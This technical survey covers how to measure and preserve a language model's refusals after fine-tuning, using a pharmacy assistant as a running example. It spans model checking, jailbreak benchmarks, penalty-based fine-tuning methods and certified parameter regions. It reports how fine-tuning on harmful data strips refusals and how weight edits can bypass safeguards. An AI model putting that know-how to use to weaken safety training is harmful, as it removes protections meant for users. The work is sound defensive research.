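A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so the whole tree is far too large to build. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMCHECKER, which builds only the most probable part of the tree. The user supplies a starting text, a PCTL formula, the number of tokens to generate, a function that scores text, and two limits called α and k.

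At each prefix, LLMCHECKER selects tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has selected k tokens. It adds a state for each of these tokens and one terminal state for all the remaining probability, then repeats this for each new prefix. The scoring function labels each state with a whole number that the formula can refer to, such as a count of male and female words. A separate program, Storm, then checks the formula on the finished chain.

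The restriction is reasonable if most of the probability lies on a few tokens. Gross and colleagues measured this on 153 prompts and found that Google's Gemma models put more than 90% of the probability on three tokens on average. Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same share.

They then checked models with up to 7 billion parameters at temperature 1. The properties they checked concerned gender, copyright, sentiment and readability, not refusals.

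| Model | Property of the text | α | k | Tokens | States | Total time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.20% |
| Genstruct-7B | leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 28,528 | 55 minutes | 2.24% |
| Llama-2-7B | leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 188,108 | 9.2 hours | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 13.3 hours | 3.65% |
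| Gemma-7B | resembles a protected text | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,823 | 2.3 minutes | 33% |
| Llama-2-7B | positive sentiment | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 690 | 2 minutes | 1% |
| Gemma-2B | stays readable | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 3,906 | 1 minute | 1.58% |
| Llama-2-7B | stays readable | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 20,953 | 31 minutes | 0.00% |

*Selected results of Gross and colleagues. The total time adds the time for encoding the chain to the time for building and checking it.*

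The number of states depends heavily on how widely a model spreads its probability. With the same prompt and limits, Mistral-7B produced 255,085 states and Gemma-7B only 94, although Gemma-7B's output for that prompt wasn't useful.

### How quickly the tree grows

If the tool keeps three tokens at every step, the tree has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, strings after 10 steps and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, after 20. If the pharmacy's computer can process 1,000 prefixes a second, it takes about 30 seconds to build the tree to 10 tokens and about 20 days to build it to 20. Twenty tokens are barely enough for a refusal and a referral to a doctor, and the "That said, two a day would be fine" may come later.

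Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, process all prefixes of the same length together in batches, which can shorten the running time. The number of successive rounds then grows with the length of the answer (20 tokens, for example) rather than with the number of prefixes, which is in the billions for answers of that length. The computer still has to process every prefix, so the total work still grows with the number of prefixes.

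A lower k makes the tree smaller but can leave out violations. Gross and colleagues checked two tokens of Gemma-2B's output with α at 0.9. With k at 32,000, which in effect removes the limit, the chain had 9,637 states and the probability of male-leaning text was 0.5%. With k at 9, the chain had 499 states and the probability was 0.4%. The smaller chain took half a minute instead of eleven minutes, but it missed a fifth of the probability of male-leaning text.

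### How much text the tree covers

Every step discards some probability, and the losses compound. If the tool keeps 95% at each step, the tree covers text with a total probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after 10 steps and 36% after 20. In general, the tree covers at least α^L after L steps, but as Kapoor and colleagues note, this holds only if the tool reaches α at every prefix before it reaches the limit of k tokens.

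By this formula, the gender results in the table are guaranteed to cover only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the text, and the readability results only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. For Llama-2-7B, α alone therefore guarantees only that the full model's probability of male-leaning text is between 0.03% and about 67%. The true figure is probably near the bottom of that range, but the check doesn't prove it.

To support the pharmacy's limit of 0.1%, the tree would have to cover at least 99.9% of the text. The tool could then discard at most about 0.01% of the probability at each of 10 steps, or 0.0005% at each of 200 steps. It would usually have to keep many more tokens, which makes the tree grow faster.

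LLMCHECKER's conclusions are exact for a restricted generator that stops whenever the full model would generate a discarded token. Every path in the tree is also a possible answer of the full model with the same probability, so if the restricted generator outputs a new dose with probability 6.6%, the full model does so with at least that probability. The full model might still output a new dose even if the restricted generator never does, because an answer containing a discarded token could include one.

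The pharmacy could instead have the assistant's software discard the same tokens when it answers customers. The tree would then cover everything the assistant can say. The software would have to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and the check would have to use the rescaled values. In the example with phrases, the probability of a new dose would become 7.2%. Discarding the tokens solves the coverage problem but not the size problem, and the result applies only as long as nobody changes the decoding settings.

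### An interval for the full model

The same three researchers, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), addressed the coverage problem a year later in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. They restrict the chain differently, keeping every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, dropping any path whose total probability falls below 0.01%, and stopping after 20 tokens. Each path completes an output, breaks the output's grammar, or is dropped by the tool for being too improbable or too long.

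Let D be the chain, M the full model and φ a property of complete outputs, and let "lost" be the probability of all paths that don't end as complete outputs. Spieker and colleagues prove that

P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + P_D(lost)

The lower limit holds because every complete path has the same probability in the chain as in the full model. The upper limit assumes that every lost path would have satisfied φ. If φ is "states no new dose", the example with phrases gives a probability between 86.4% and 93.4%. This interval is a certificate for one prompt at one temperature. It is sound even if the tree is tiny, though a tiny tree usually gives a wide interval.

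The tool narrows the interval by expanding the discarded branches with the highest probability. It can also return the most probable path that violates the property, which would show the pharmacy the exact wording of the violation.

Their main experiment used a small GPT-2 model, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, to turn the description of a machine part into a sequence of manufacturing steps. The team checked eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of the data, and built 37,554 chains on a laptop. Versions trained on at least 15% of the data got every test sequence right under greedy decoding. Yet the version trained on 15% put an average of 9.3% of its probability on paths outside the chain, and the version trained on 70% put 2.6% there.

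The team also checked a rule that shaping must come before finishing. In versions trained on at least 10% of the data, no complete path in any chain broke the rule. Spieker and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the models never break it, because the lost paths might. For the version trained on 10%, those paths held an average of 15.5% of the probability. For the worst-trained version, five rounds of expanding more branches reduced the median loss only from 92.9% to 91.9%.

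A second experiment used an 87-million-parameter model that writes molecules as text and has a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The average chain had 13,150 states and took about nine minutes to build and check. A separate chemistry program tested whether each complete molecule was valid. A refusal detector could test a language model's answers in the same way, and any errors would carry over into the interval.

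### Harmful requests and refusals

Kapoor and colleagues applied LLMCHECKER's restriction to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They kept at most two tokens per step for eight steps, which gives up to 256 continuations per request, and had another language model judge each one. None of the four models gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding. But harmful continuations accounted for 21.1% of the probability for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, compared with 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

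These numbers are uncertain. Eight tokens are usually too few to contain anything harmful, so the judge was probably reacting to openings that sounded compliant. Because the tree keeps only two tokens per step, it may also leave out much of the probability, and more for some models than for others. Mistral's perfect score under greedy decoding is also surprising, since the same model complied with most of the harmful requests in *Refuse without Refusal*.

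*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates only a lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer, by searching for harmful branches and adding up their probabilities. The limit is valid for the full model however little of the tree the search covers. It can prove that a model violates a specification but never that it satisfies one. Many of the limits in the paper were below one in a million, and a limit that low could not show that the pharmacy's assistant exceeds 0.1%.

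*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents the most practical method so far for the full model, and it gives both an upper and a lower limit. The method always extends the most probable unfinished prefix and stops when every unresolved prefix or answer has a probability of at most ε. This avoids exponential growth in the number of model runs, because the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. An answer of up to L tokens therefore needs fewer than L/ε runs. With 32 tokens and ε at 0.001, that is at most 32,000 runs, and in the team's toxicity tests the average was about 450 to 600 for four of the five models.

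Wadhwa and colleagues checked models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on prompts written to provoke violations, taking about two minutes per prompt. The bounds they computed are sound but often far apart. For Qwen3-4B, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic answer averaged 68.4% and 90.8%. They called a prompt safe if this probability was at least 90%, which allows a violation rate of up to 10%, a hundred times the pharmacy's limit.

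Refusals are particularly hard to certify this way. The team studied two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For cases where a model had decided in its reasoning to refuse, the team calculated limits for the answer that followed. BEAVER certified the answer as safe in 45 of 103 cases for one model and 1 of 301 for the other. In most of the remaining cases the result was inconclusive, because the models could phrase the refusal in many ways, each with a probability below ε. If a model has 10,000 equally likely ways to refuse, each has a probability of 0.01%, and a search with ε set to 0.1% resolves none of them.

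Model checking is better at finding lost refusals than at proving that the update preserved them. Once the text states a new dose, the tool can count the whole branch as a violation without exploring the rest of it, but after a refusal it has to keep exploring.

### What to rebuild after an update

Every transition probability in the tree depends on the model's parameters, so an update can change all of them and, as a result, which tokens are kept. The old result is therefore not reliable evidence about the new model. Spieker and colleagues' eight versions differ in training data and aren't successive updates, but they show how much the chains can change. The average chain had 934 states for the version trained on 1% of the data, 55 at 5% and 16 at 10%.

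After an update, the pharmacy can keep the prompt, the formula and the limits. It can also keep the labels for any text that appears in both trees, provided it hasn't changed the detector. It can start from the old tree by running the new model on the same prefixes and measuring how much probability now falls outside them. If the new assistant begins 30% of its answers with "Let's", and the old tree never included that opening, the lost probability will be at least 30%. The interval is still valid, but to narrow it the pharmacy has to expand the new branch.

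Intervals can also be used to compare the two models. If the probability of a new dose was between 0.1% and 0.4% before the update and is between 2% and 3% after it, the update has certainly weakened the model's refusal of that prompt. If the intervals overlap, the comparison is inconclusive.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to paraphrases

Every state in the chain contains the original prompt. If the customer writes "Put me down for another at bedtime" instead of "Change it to two", the model starts from a different state, and none of the calculated probabilities apply. Changing even one word can change the probabilities. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in one of their starting texts with each of four synonyms and checked the next three tokens. The probability of male-leaning text was much higher with "athlete" and "champ" than with "contestant" and "jock".

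The pharmacy therefore needs a separate tree for each wording, and it can't list every wording. It can instead draw prompts at random from its distribution of requests, check each one and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to the results. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with 300 prompts per task. On a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, BEAVER proved that Gemma-3-12B had more than a 10% chance of revealing one on 145 of the prompts. At 95% confidence, the same is true of at least 42.6% of the prompts in the distribution.

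However, ordinary sampling gives a tighter limit on the average violation rate for less work. Suppose the pharmacy checks 2,995 random prompts and proves for each that the probability of a new dose is at most 1%. It can then conclude, at 95% confidence, that the average violation rate is at most 1.1%. If it had instead drawn one answer to each prompt and found no violations, the limit would have been 0.1%. Model checking makes more sense for a few fixed prompts on which even a rare failure would be serious, such as a request to double the dose of a blood thinner.

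## Fine-tuning rules that protect refusals without proof

Testing and model checking can show that an updated model has lost refusals, but neither can restore them. If the pharmacy's assistant keeps failing its tests, the developers need a way of fine-tuning that does less damage. Many of the methods that researchers have proposed add a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · penalty(θ)

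The task loss rewards the model for learning the leaflets, the penalty discourages changes that might weaken refusals, and λ sets the balance between them. Some methods try to hold the important parameters fixed, while others do this for the direction of the update, the model's internal state or the probabilities of certain words. Other methods leave the training unchanged and repair the model afterwards.

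### Important parameters

Researchers at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017 to stop a network from forgetting one task while it learns another. It works as if a spring connected each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs for the parameters that matter more:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i in the base model, and Fᵢ is its importance for the behaviour the developer wants to keep. To protect the dose refusals, the pharmacy would have the base model answer dose-change requests and calculate

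Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(a | x; θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²

over the requests x and the sampled answers a. If Fᵢ is 100, moving the parameter by 0.1 adds 0.5λ to the loss. If Fᵢ is 1, the same move adds only 0.005λ. Training therefore mostly changes parameters that have little effect on answers about doses.

The penalty approximates the change in the model's answer probabilities from the base model, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For a small update Δ, this divergence is about ½ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ, where the Fᵢⱼ are the entries of the Fisher information matrix. For a model with eight billion parameters, the matrix would have about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal ones. The penalty therefore can't account for changes to two parameters that cancel or reinforce each other.

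### The direction of the update

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises changes in most directions but leaves one free. The method needs both the base model and the pretrained model it came from. Many companies publish the two together.

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the base model's to get the alignment direction d.
2. During fine-tuning, split the update Δ into a part along d, which is d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀΔ, and a remainder perpendicular to d.
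3. Add λ times the length of the perpendicular part to the task loss, and train as usual.

The idea came from an experiment in which the team moved the weights of three models along d and along a direction obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. Llama-2, Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 could be moved about 13, 44 and 67 times as far along d as along the harmful direction before they became unsafe.

In the main tests, the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA for ten epochs on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. A judge model then labelled the answers to new malicious instructions. Averaged over four tasks, 35.5% of the answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.9% with AsFT, while task accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.6%. Across four models trained to classify news, AsFT cut harmful answers from 43.1% to 7.6% and lowered accuracy by half a point. When the news data contained no harmful examples,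 which is closer to the pharmacy's situation, only 2.4% of answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT, so that test gives little evidence about how well AsFT protects refusals.

The directional explanation is less convincing than the results. The difference d contains everything the model learned after pretraining, including how to follow instructions and format answers, so it isn't purely a safety direction. Yang and colleagues also found that updates from harmful data are nearly perpendicular to d, with an average cosine of about 0.0006, but so is almost any unrelated direction in a space with billions of dimensions. The random directions in the same test had a cosine of only 0.0085.

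The cosine is so small that the perpendicular part is practically the whole update, so AsFT may work mainly by keeping the update short. This would also explain why harmful answers stayed frequent when only the part along d was penalised. The paper's six baselines don't include the obvious comparison, a plain penalty on the length of the update.

### The model's internal state

RefusalGuard, which Asif and Amiri based on their analysis of refusal directions, freezes all the base model's weights and trains small modules that edit the activations h while the model processes text.

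1. At each chosen layer of the base model, find a few directions associated with refusal and store them as perpendicular unit vectors in a matrix B.
2. Insert a module that replaces h with h̃ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), where the matrices R and W have only a few rows.
3. For each training example, measure how much of the edit lies along the refusal directions: ‖BBᵀ(h̃ − h)‖².
4. Average this over the edited tokens and the examples, add up the layers, multiply by λ and add the result to the task loss.
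5. Adjust R, W and b by gradient descent, and keep B fixed throughout.

The most relevant test for the pharmacy used MedQA, a set of medical questions with no harmful examples. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 33% to 38% of the prompts in three collections of harmful requests. With RefusalGuard, it complied with 4.0% to 5.2%, and its accuracy on MedQA was 77.5%, compared with 79.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on school mathematics and on general instructions gave similar results.

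In a harsher test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on ten harmful examples. It then complied with 69% to 75% of the harmful requests after LoRA, but with only 0.9% to 2.0% after RefusalGuard. The loss in performance was also larger, with 67% accuracy on school mathematics instead of 76%.

LoRA and RefusalGuard differ in more than the penalty, so it is fairer to compare runs that train the same modules with different values of λ. With λ at zero, the rate of successful attacks rose from 7% to 41% during training. With λ at 0.1, it rose to 12%. With λ at 0.5, it stayed at 7%, but the task score was 0.749, compared with 0.781 without the penalty. The penalty limits the rise in successful attacks, but a setting that barely lowers the task score doesn't preserve every refusal.

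The paper's measures also give conflicting results about how safe the resulting models are. After fine-tuning on the ten harmful examples, the Llama model with RefusalGuard refused 99.2% of the requests in AdvBench, yet 21% of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness grade. At least 20% of the answers must therefore have been counted as both refusals and severely harmful, so at least one of the two measures was wrong about many of them. The very low compliance rates are somewhat suspect until someone reads those answers.

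### The probabilities of certain words

Refusals usually begin with a few familiar words, and several methods are designed to keep those words likely. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposed limiting how far fine-tuning shifts the model's probabilities at the first few positions of an answer. As the shift at a position approaches a set threshold, the training loss gives that position less weight, which slows further change there.

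*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) protects particular tokens instead. Its method, PACT, has a base model answer harmful questions and compares every token's probability with the one the pretrained model assigns at the same position. It keeps the 50 tokens with the largest average increase. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or" and a comma. Making these 50 tokens more likely in the pretrained model cut the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model can evidently refuse in other words.

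During fine-tuning, PACT penalises differences between the two models' probabilities for these tokens and gives more weight to tokens with larger increases. A harmful training answer can make even the base model less likely to refuse from that point on, so PACT mixes in the base model's predictions from the answer without the user's prompt. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, this step cut the attack success rate from 51.5% to 10.5%, a larger improvement than that from choosing and weighting the tokens.

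Wang and colleagues also tested two competing methods, AsFT and Safe LoRA, which projects some layers of a finished LoRA update onto a subspace derived from the alignment direction. They trained four models on school mathematics with 10% harmful data.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT | Safe LoRA | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 71.3% | 9.3% | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 81.5% | 97.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
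| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.0% | 63.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 67.4% | 12.1% |

*Share of harmful requests in StrongREJECT that drew an unsafe answer, as Wang and colleagues measured it with Llama Guard.*

AsFT worked well on two models, did almost nothing for Gemma and left Llama-3.1-8B less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did. The team that ran these tests had an interest in making its own method look good, and AsFT might have done better with different settings. But a developer still can't assume that a method will work on a new model just because it worked on others.

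PACT's task accuracy was between 2.2 points lower and 4.0 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. On news data without harmful examples, PACT lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and unsafe answers only from 1.3% to 1.0%.

### Repair after training

Some developers can't change the training procedure, for example because they use a standard software library. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) repairs the model after training by blending parts of it with a safer model.

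1. Fine-tune the base model on the task with LoRA, which gives an update ΔW_f for each layer.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, which gives an update ΔW_s for each layer.
3. For each layer, subtract the pretrained weights from the base model's weights to get V, and calculate C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.
4. Calculate the cosine between ΔW_f and CΔW_f.
5. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW_f with αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

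A threshold of about 0.7 usually worked best, with α at 0.7 or 0.8, so the merged layers keep most of what they learned. The repair can run on an ordinary processor, and the pharmacy could reuse the safe copy for each new update of the same base model.

Djuhera and colleagues tested four models on school mathematics and medical questions, without adding harmful data. They measured harmful answers with Llama Guard on two benchmarks, sampling at temperature 1.

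| Model | Harmful answers: before | After fine-tuning | After merging | Maths accuracy: fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 78.4% |

*Results of Djuhera and colleagues on the DirectHarm benchmark after fine-tuning on school mathematics.*

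Merging barely reduced accuracy, and three of the models gave fewer harmful answers than they had before fine-tuning. The method therefore adds safety training as well as undoing damage, and a merged model could gain many refusals while losing some that the base model had. The benchmarks don't include harmless questions with alarming wording, so over-refusal could have risen unnoticed.

The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team used DirectHarm both to select the safe copies and to tune τ and α. A much simpler remedy, adding 2,500 safety examples to the training data, left 7.5% harmful answers for Llama-2-7B, the same as merging, and 12.5% to 13.7% for the other models.

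Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, adjust the fine-tuned weights directly. Their goal is to raise the loss on a set of harmful examples, which makes that text less likely, while letting the loss on task examples rise by no more than 0.1. The adjustment is

Δθ = H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on the harmful examples and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss. H describes how sharply the task loss curves in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks changes that would damage the task.

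Suppose there are two parameters, g is (1, 1), and H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. A tenth of the calculated step is (0.001, 0.1). It raises the harmful loss by 0.101 and, if the task loss starts at a minimum, raises the task loss by about 0.005. A plain gradient step with the same effect on the harmful loss would raise the task loss by about 0.129, or 25 times as much.

For a language model, Bach and colleagues adjust only the LoRA parameters and approximate H⁻¹ from a short record of gradients. The approximation drops the explicit limit on step size, so they scale the step by hand. They applied the method to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on Dolly, and reported fewer harmful responses and equal or better task performance.

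They argue that such small corrections are enough because fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it. As evidence, they cite a correlation of 0.85 to 0.995 between each model's losses on harmful examples before and after fine-tuning. However, the correlation would be 1 if fine-tuning lowered every loss by the same amount, so it can't show that refusals survived. The objective also doesn't determine what the model will write in place of the harmful text.

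### Why none of this is a certificate

A certificate would need a firm limit on some quantity and a proof that every model within that limit gives the specified refusals. These methods control quantities such as distance, direction or similarity, but nobody has proved that limiting them preserves the refusals. Methods that use a penalty also lack the firm limit, because training can increase the penalty if that reduces the task loss by more.

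An example with two parameters shows how fine-tuning can change a decision while the penalty stays small. Suppose the assistant gives weight θ₁ to signs that a customer wants a new dose and weight θ₂ to signs that the question is routine. One message contains both signs equally, and the assistant refuses it if θ₁ − θ₂ is above zero. The penalty is elastic weight consolidation, with λ and both importances set to 1.

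| | θ₁, θ₂ | Penalty | θ₁ − θ₂ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.00, 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | refuses |
| Update A | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.0001 | −0.01 | grants the new dose |
| Update B | 1.10, 1.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 | refuses |

Update A loses the refusal even though its penalty is a hundredth of update B's. A similarity check would also miss the loss, since the cosine similarity between the weights before and after update A is 0.99995. Such reversals can happen in a real model under greedy decoding, because a tiny change in probability can put a different token first.

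For this one message, it is easy to prove that no update shorter than 0.007 can reverse the decision, because θ₁ − θ₂ can't change by more than √2 times the update's length. Projecting longer updates back within that length would turn the rule into a certificate for this message. A certificate for a transformer would require proving a similar bound through dozens of layers and for every request in the specification.

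Some gaps come from the formulas themselves. In AsFT, an update of exactly −d has no perpendicular part, so its penalty is zero, but it turns the base model back into the pretrained model, which has little tendency to refuse. SafeMERGE's cosine is the same for ΔW_f and −ΔW_f, so an update that undoes the safety training in a layer gets the same score as one that reinforces it. If PACT's software rescales both models' probabilities to add up to 1 over the 50 tokens, the penalty depends only on how likely those tokens are relative to each other, so all of them could become a hundred times less likely without penalty.

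RefusalGuard and PACT also calculate their penalties on the training examples. For the pharmacy, these would be questions about leaflets and might not include any requests to change a dose. The edits could then leave the refusal directions unchanged on every leaflet question but change them on dose-change requests. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by adding dose-change requests to the examples used to calculate the penalty, but this still covers only those requests.

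Distance is also unreliable because the same small change to a weight can affect one model's output far more than another's, as with the balanced and lopsided models. Unlike a plain limit on distance, elastic weight consolidation corrects for this in that example, because the importance it assigns to w₂ grows with the square of w₁.

### Why developers should still use them

All of the methods here with published results work on complete language models that write ordinary answers. AsFT, RefusalGuard, PACT and SafeMERGE tested models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, much larger than the small networks and single layers for which researchers have proved that refusals survive fine-tuning. A pharmacy that has to release an assistant this month can apply one of these methods now, and the measured reductions in harmful answers are often large.

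The lack of a proof also matters less if the pharmacy tests the result. The Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't depend on how the developers trained the model, so it is as valid after RefusalGuard as after ordinary fine-tuning, provided that they chose λ and the other settings using prompts outside the test set. A protective method can make an update much more likely to pass. If it lowers the true violation rate from 0.05% to 0.01%, the chance of finding no violations in 2,995 prompts rises from 22% to 74%.

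## Regions of parameters certified to keep a property

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds a region of parameter values around the base model before fine-tuning and proves that every model in it meets a specification. If an update leaves the region, the method moves it back to the edge, so the developer can fine-tune on any data with any algorithm. The proofs cover small image classifiers and single layers attached to larger networks, but not language models that write answers.

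### A region for two weights

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant computes a refusal score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ describe the customer's message, and refuses if the score is above zero. The base model's weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. A dose-change message with x = (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the assistant refuses it.

Now let an update move each weight by at most a in either direction. The worst update lowers both weights by a, and the score becomes

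(2 − a) × 1 + (−1 − a) × 0.5 = 1.5 − 1.5a

This is above zero for every a below 1, which proves the refusal for infinitely many updated models without training or testing any of them.

A second dose-change message, (1, 1.5), has a score of 0.5. Its worst score is 0.5 − 2.5a, so the region protects both refusals only if a is below 0.2. Adding a request to the specification can shrink the region but never enlarge it.

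Routine questions limit how far the weights can rise. The assistant should keep answering the question (0.2, 1), which has a score of −0.6. The worst update raises both weights by a, which gives a score of −0.6 + 1.2a, so a must be below 0.5. The pharmacy could therefore let each weight fall by almost 0.2 or rise by almost 0.5.

Suppose the pharmacy lets each weight move by up to 0.19 in either direction, and fine-tuning on the leaflets produces the weights 1.4 and −1.1. The second message would then score −0.25, and the customer would get the new dose. But the first weight has moved by 0.6, so the software sets it to 1.81, the nearest permitted value. The second weight has moved by only 0.1, so it stays at −1.1. The score is now 0.16, and the assistant refuses. Moving an update to the nearest point of a region is called projection. It may undo some of what the assistant learned from the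 leaflets.

### Safe update mechanisms and certified regions

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start with a function φ(θ, x, y) that measures how badly a model with parameters θ handles one example, so lower values are better. An update mechanism M takes the current parameters and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the parameters. It is δ-safe if

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every dataset D′

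where E is the average over the distribution of examples for the old task. If the pharmacy sets φ to 1 when the model fails to refuse and to 0 otherwise, this average is the violation rate, and δ is the highest rate the specification allows.

A guarantee that holds for every dataset also covers one that an attacker has written to remove refusals. Penalties and repairs that work without proof don't offer this guarantee. It applies only to fine-tuning that goes through the mechanism, and anyone who holds the weights can bypass the mechanism by editing them directly.

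D′ can also be empty, so the base model has to meet the limit. A mechanism that never changes the model is then δ-safe, because the definition doesn't require an update to be useful.

A locally invariant domain, or certified region, is a connected set T of parameter values that contains θ and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

*SafeAdapt* (2026), which applies the idea to programs that learn to act, calls a certified region a Rashomon set. A certified region is a set of permitted values for all of a model's parameters, whereas a "safety region" in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) is a subset of the parameters that researchers think is responsible for the model's safe behaviour.

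Any mechanism becomes δ-safe if its results are projected onto T. A region containing only θ would qualify but would prevent all learning, so the team looks for the largest region that qualifies. Enlarging a region cannot raise the best achievable loss on the new task.

Searching all possible shapes is infeasible, so the team mainly uses boxes, which give each parameter its own lower and upper limit. Projecting onto a box only requires clipping each parameter to its interval.

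### Interval bound propagation

In a network with several layers, the worst case is harder to find because changes in one layer alter the inputs of the next. Interval bound propagation replaces every uncertain number with an interval and calculates with the intervals.

1. Start with a fixed input, such as one customer message.
2. Multiply it by the intervals of the first layer's weights and add the intervals of the biases.
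3. Apply the activation function, such as ReLU, to both ends of each resulting interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the following layers.
5. At the output, take the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still wins, every model in the box classifies this input correctly.

For step 2, the team writes each interval as a centre and a radius. If A has centre A_μ and radius A_r, and B has centre B_μ and radius B_r, their product lies within

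A_μB_μ ± (|A_μ|B_r + A_r|B_μ| + A_rB_r)

For a weight between 1.9 and 2.1 and an activation between 0.8 and 1.2, this gives 2 ± 0.52, or 1.48 to 2.52. The true range is 1.52 to 2.52. The bound is slightly too wide, but it includes every possible value. The check is therefore sound, though it can reject a box in which every model is acceptable. Checking an input this way takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network on it.

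### Searching for the largest box

The search has to make the box T as large as possible while keeping φ̄(T), the average worst-case bound over a sample of examples, at or below δ. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine the two aims in one quantity:

L = size of T + λ(δ − φ̄(T))

The algorithm is called primal-dual because it adjusts the box and the multiplier λ in turn. If φ̄(T) exceeds δ, it raises λ, which makes the violation count for more. Otherwise it lowers λ, though never below zero. It then moves the limits of the box slightly in the direction that increases L. (Both formulas appear in the paper with their signs reversed, as they would be for −L.)

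Gradient methods need a smooth φ, but accuracy changes abruptly when an answer goes from right to wrong. The search therefore uses soft accuracy, the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The finished box might slightly violate the limit, so the team then computes the certificate with ordinary accuracy.

The largest box can be a poor choice for the next task. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that gave the best accuracy on the second task had appeared early. The search had apparently enlarged the box by widening the intervals of weights with little influence, leaving almost no room to change the weights that the second task needed. The method therefore stops the search early, saves several boxes along the way and certifies each one. During fine-tuning, it can project the weights onto the nearest box or onto the one that gives the lowest loss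 on the new examples.

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) designed the forerunner of this method, InterContiNet, for networks that learn several tasks in sequence (*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*). InterContiNet trains the weights, then shrinks an interval around each one until the network is guaranteed to keep a chosen share of its accuracy. The intervals for each later task must lie inside those for the previous task.

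In one test on pictures of clothing, InterContiNet reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. Guaranteeing 95% of that accuracy set a minimum of about 90.5%. Accuracy on the first task still stayed above 90% throughout when only 5% was guaranteed, so a network can forget little even if its guaranteed minimum is low.

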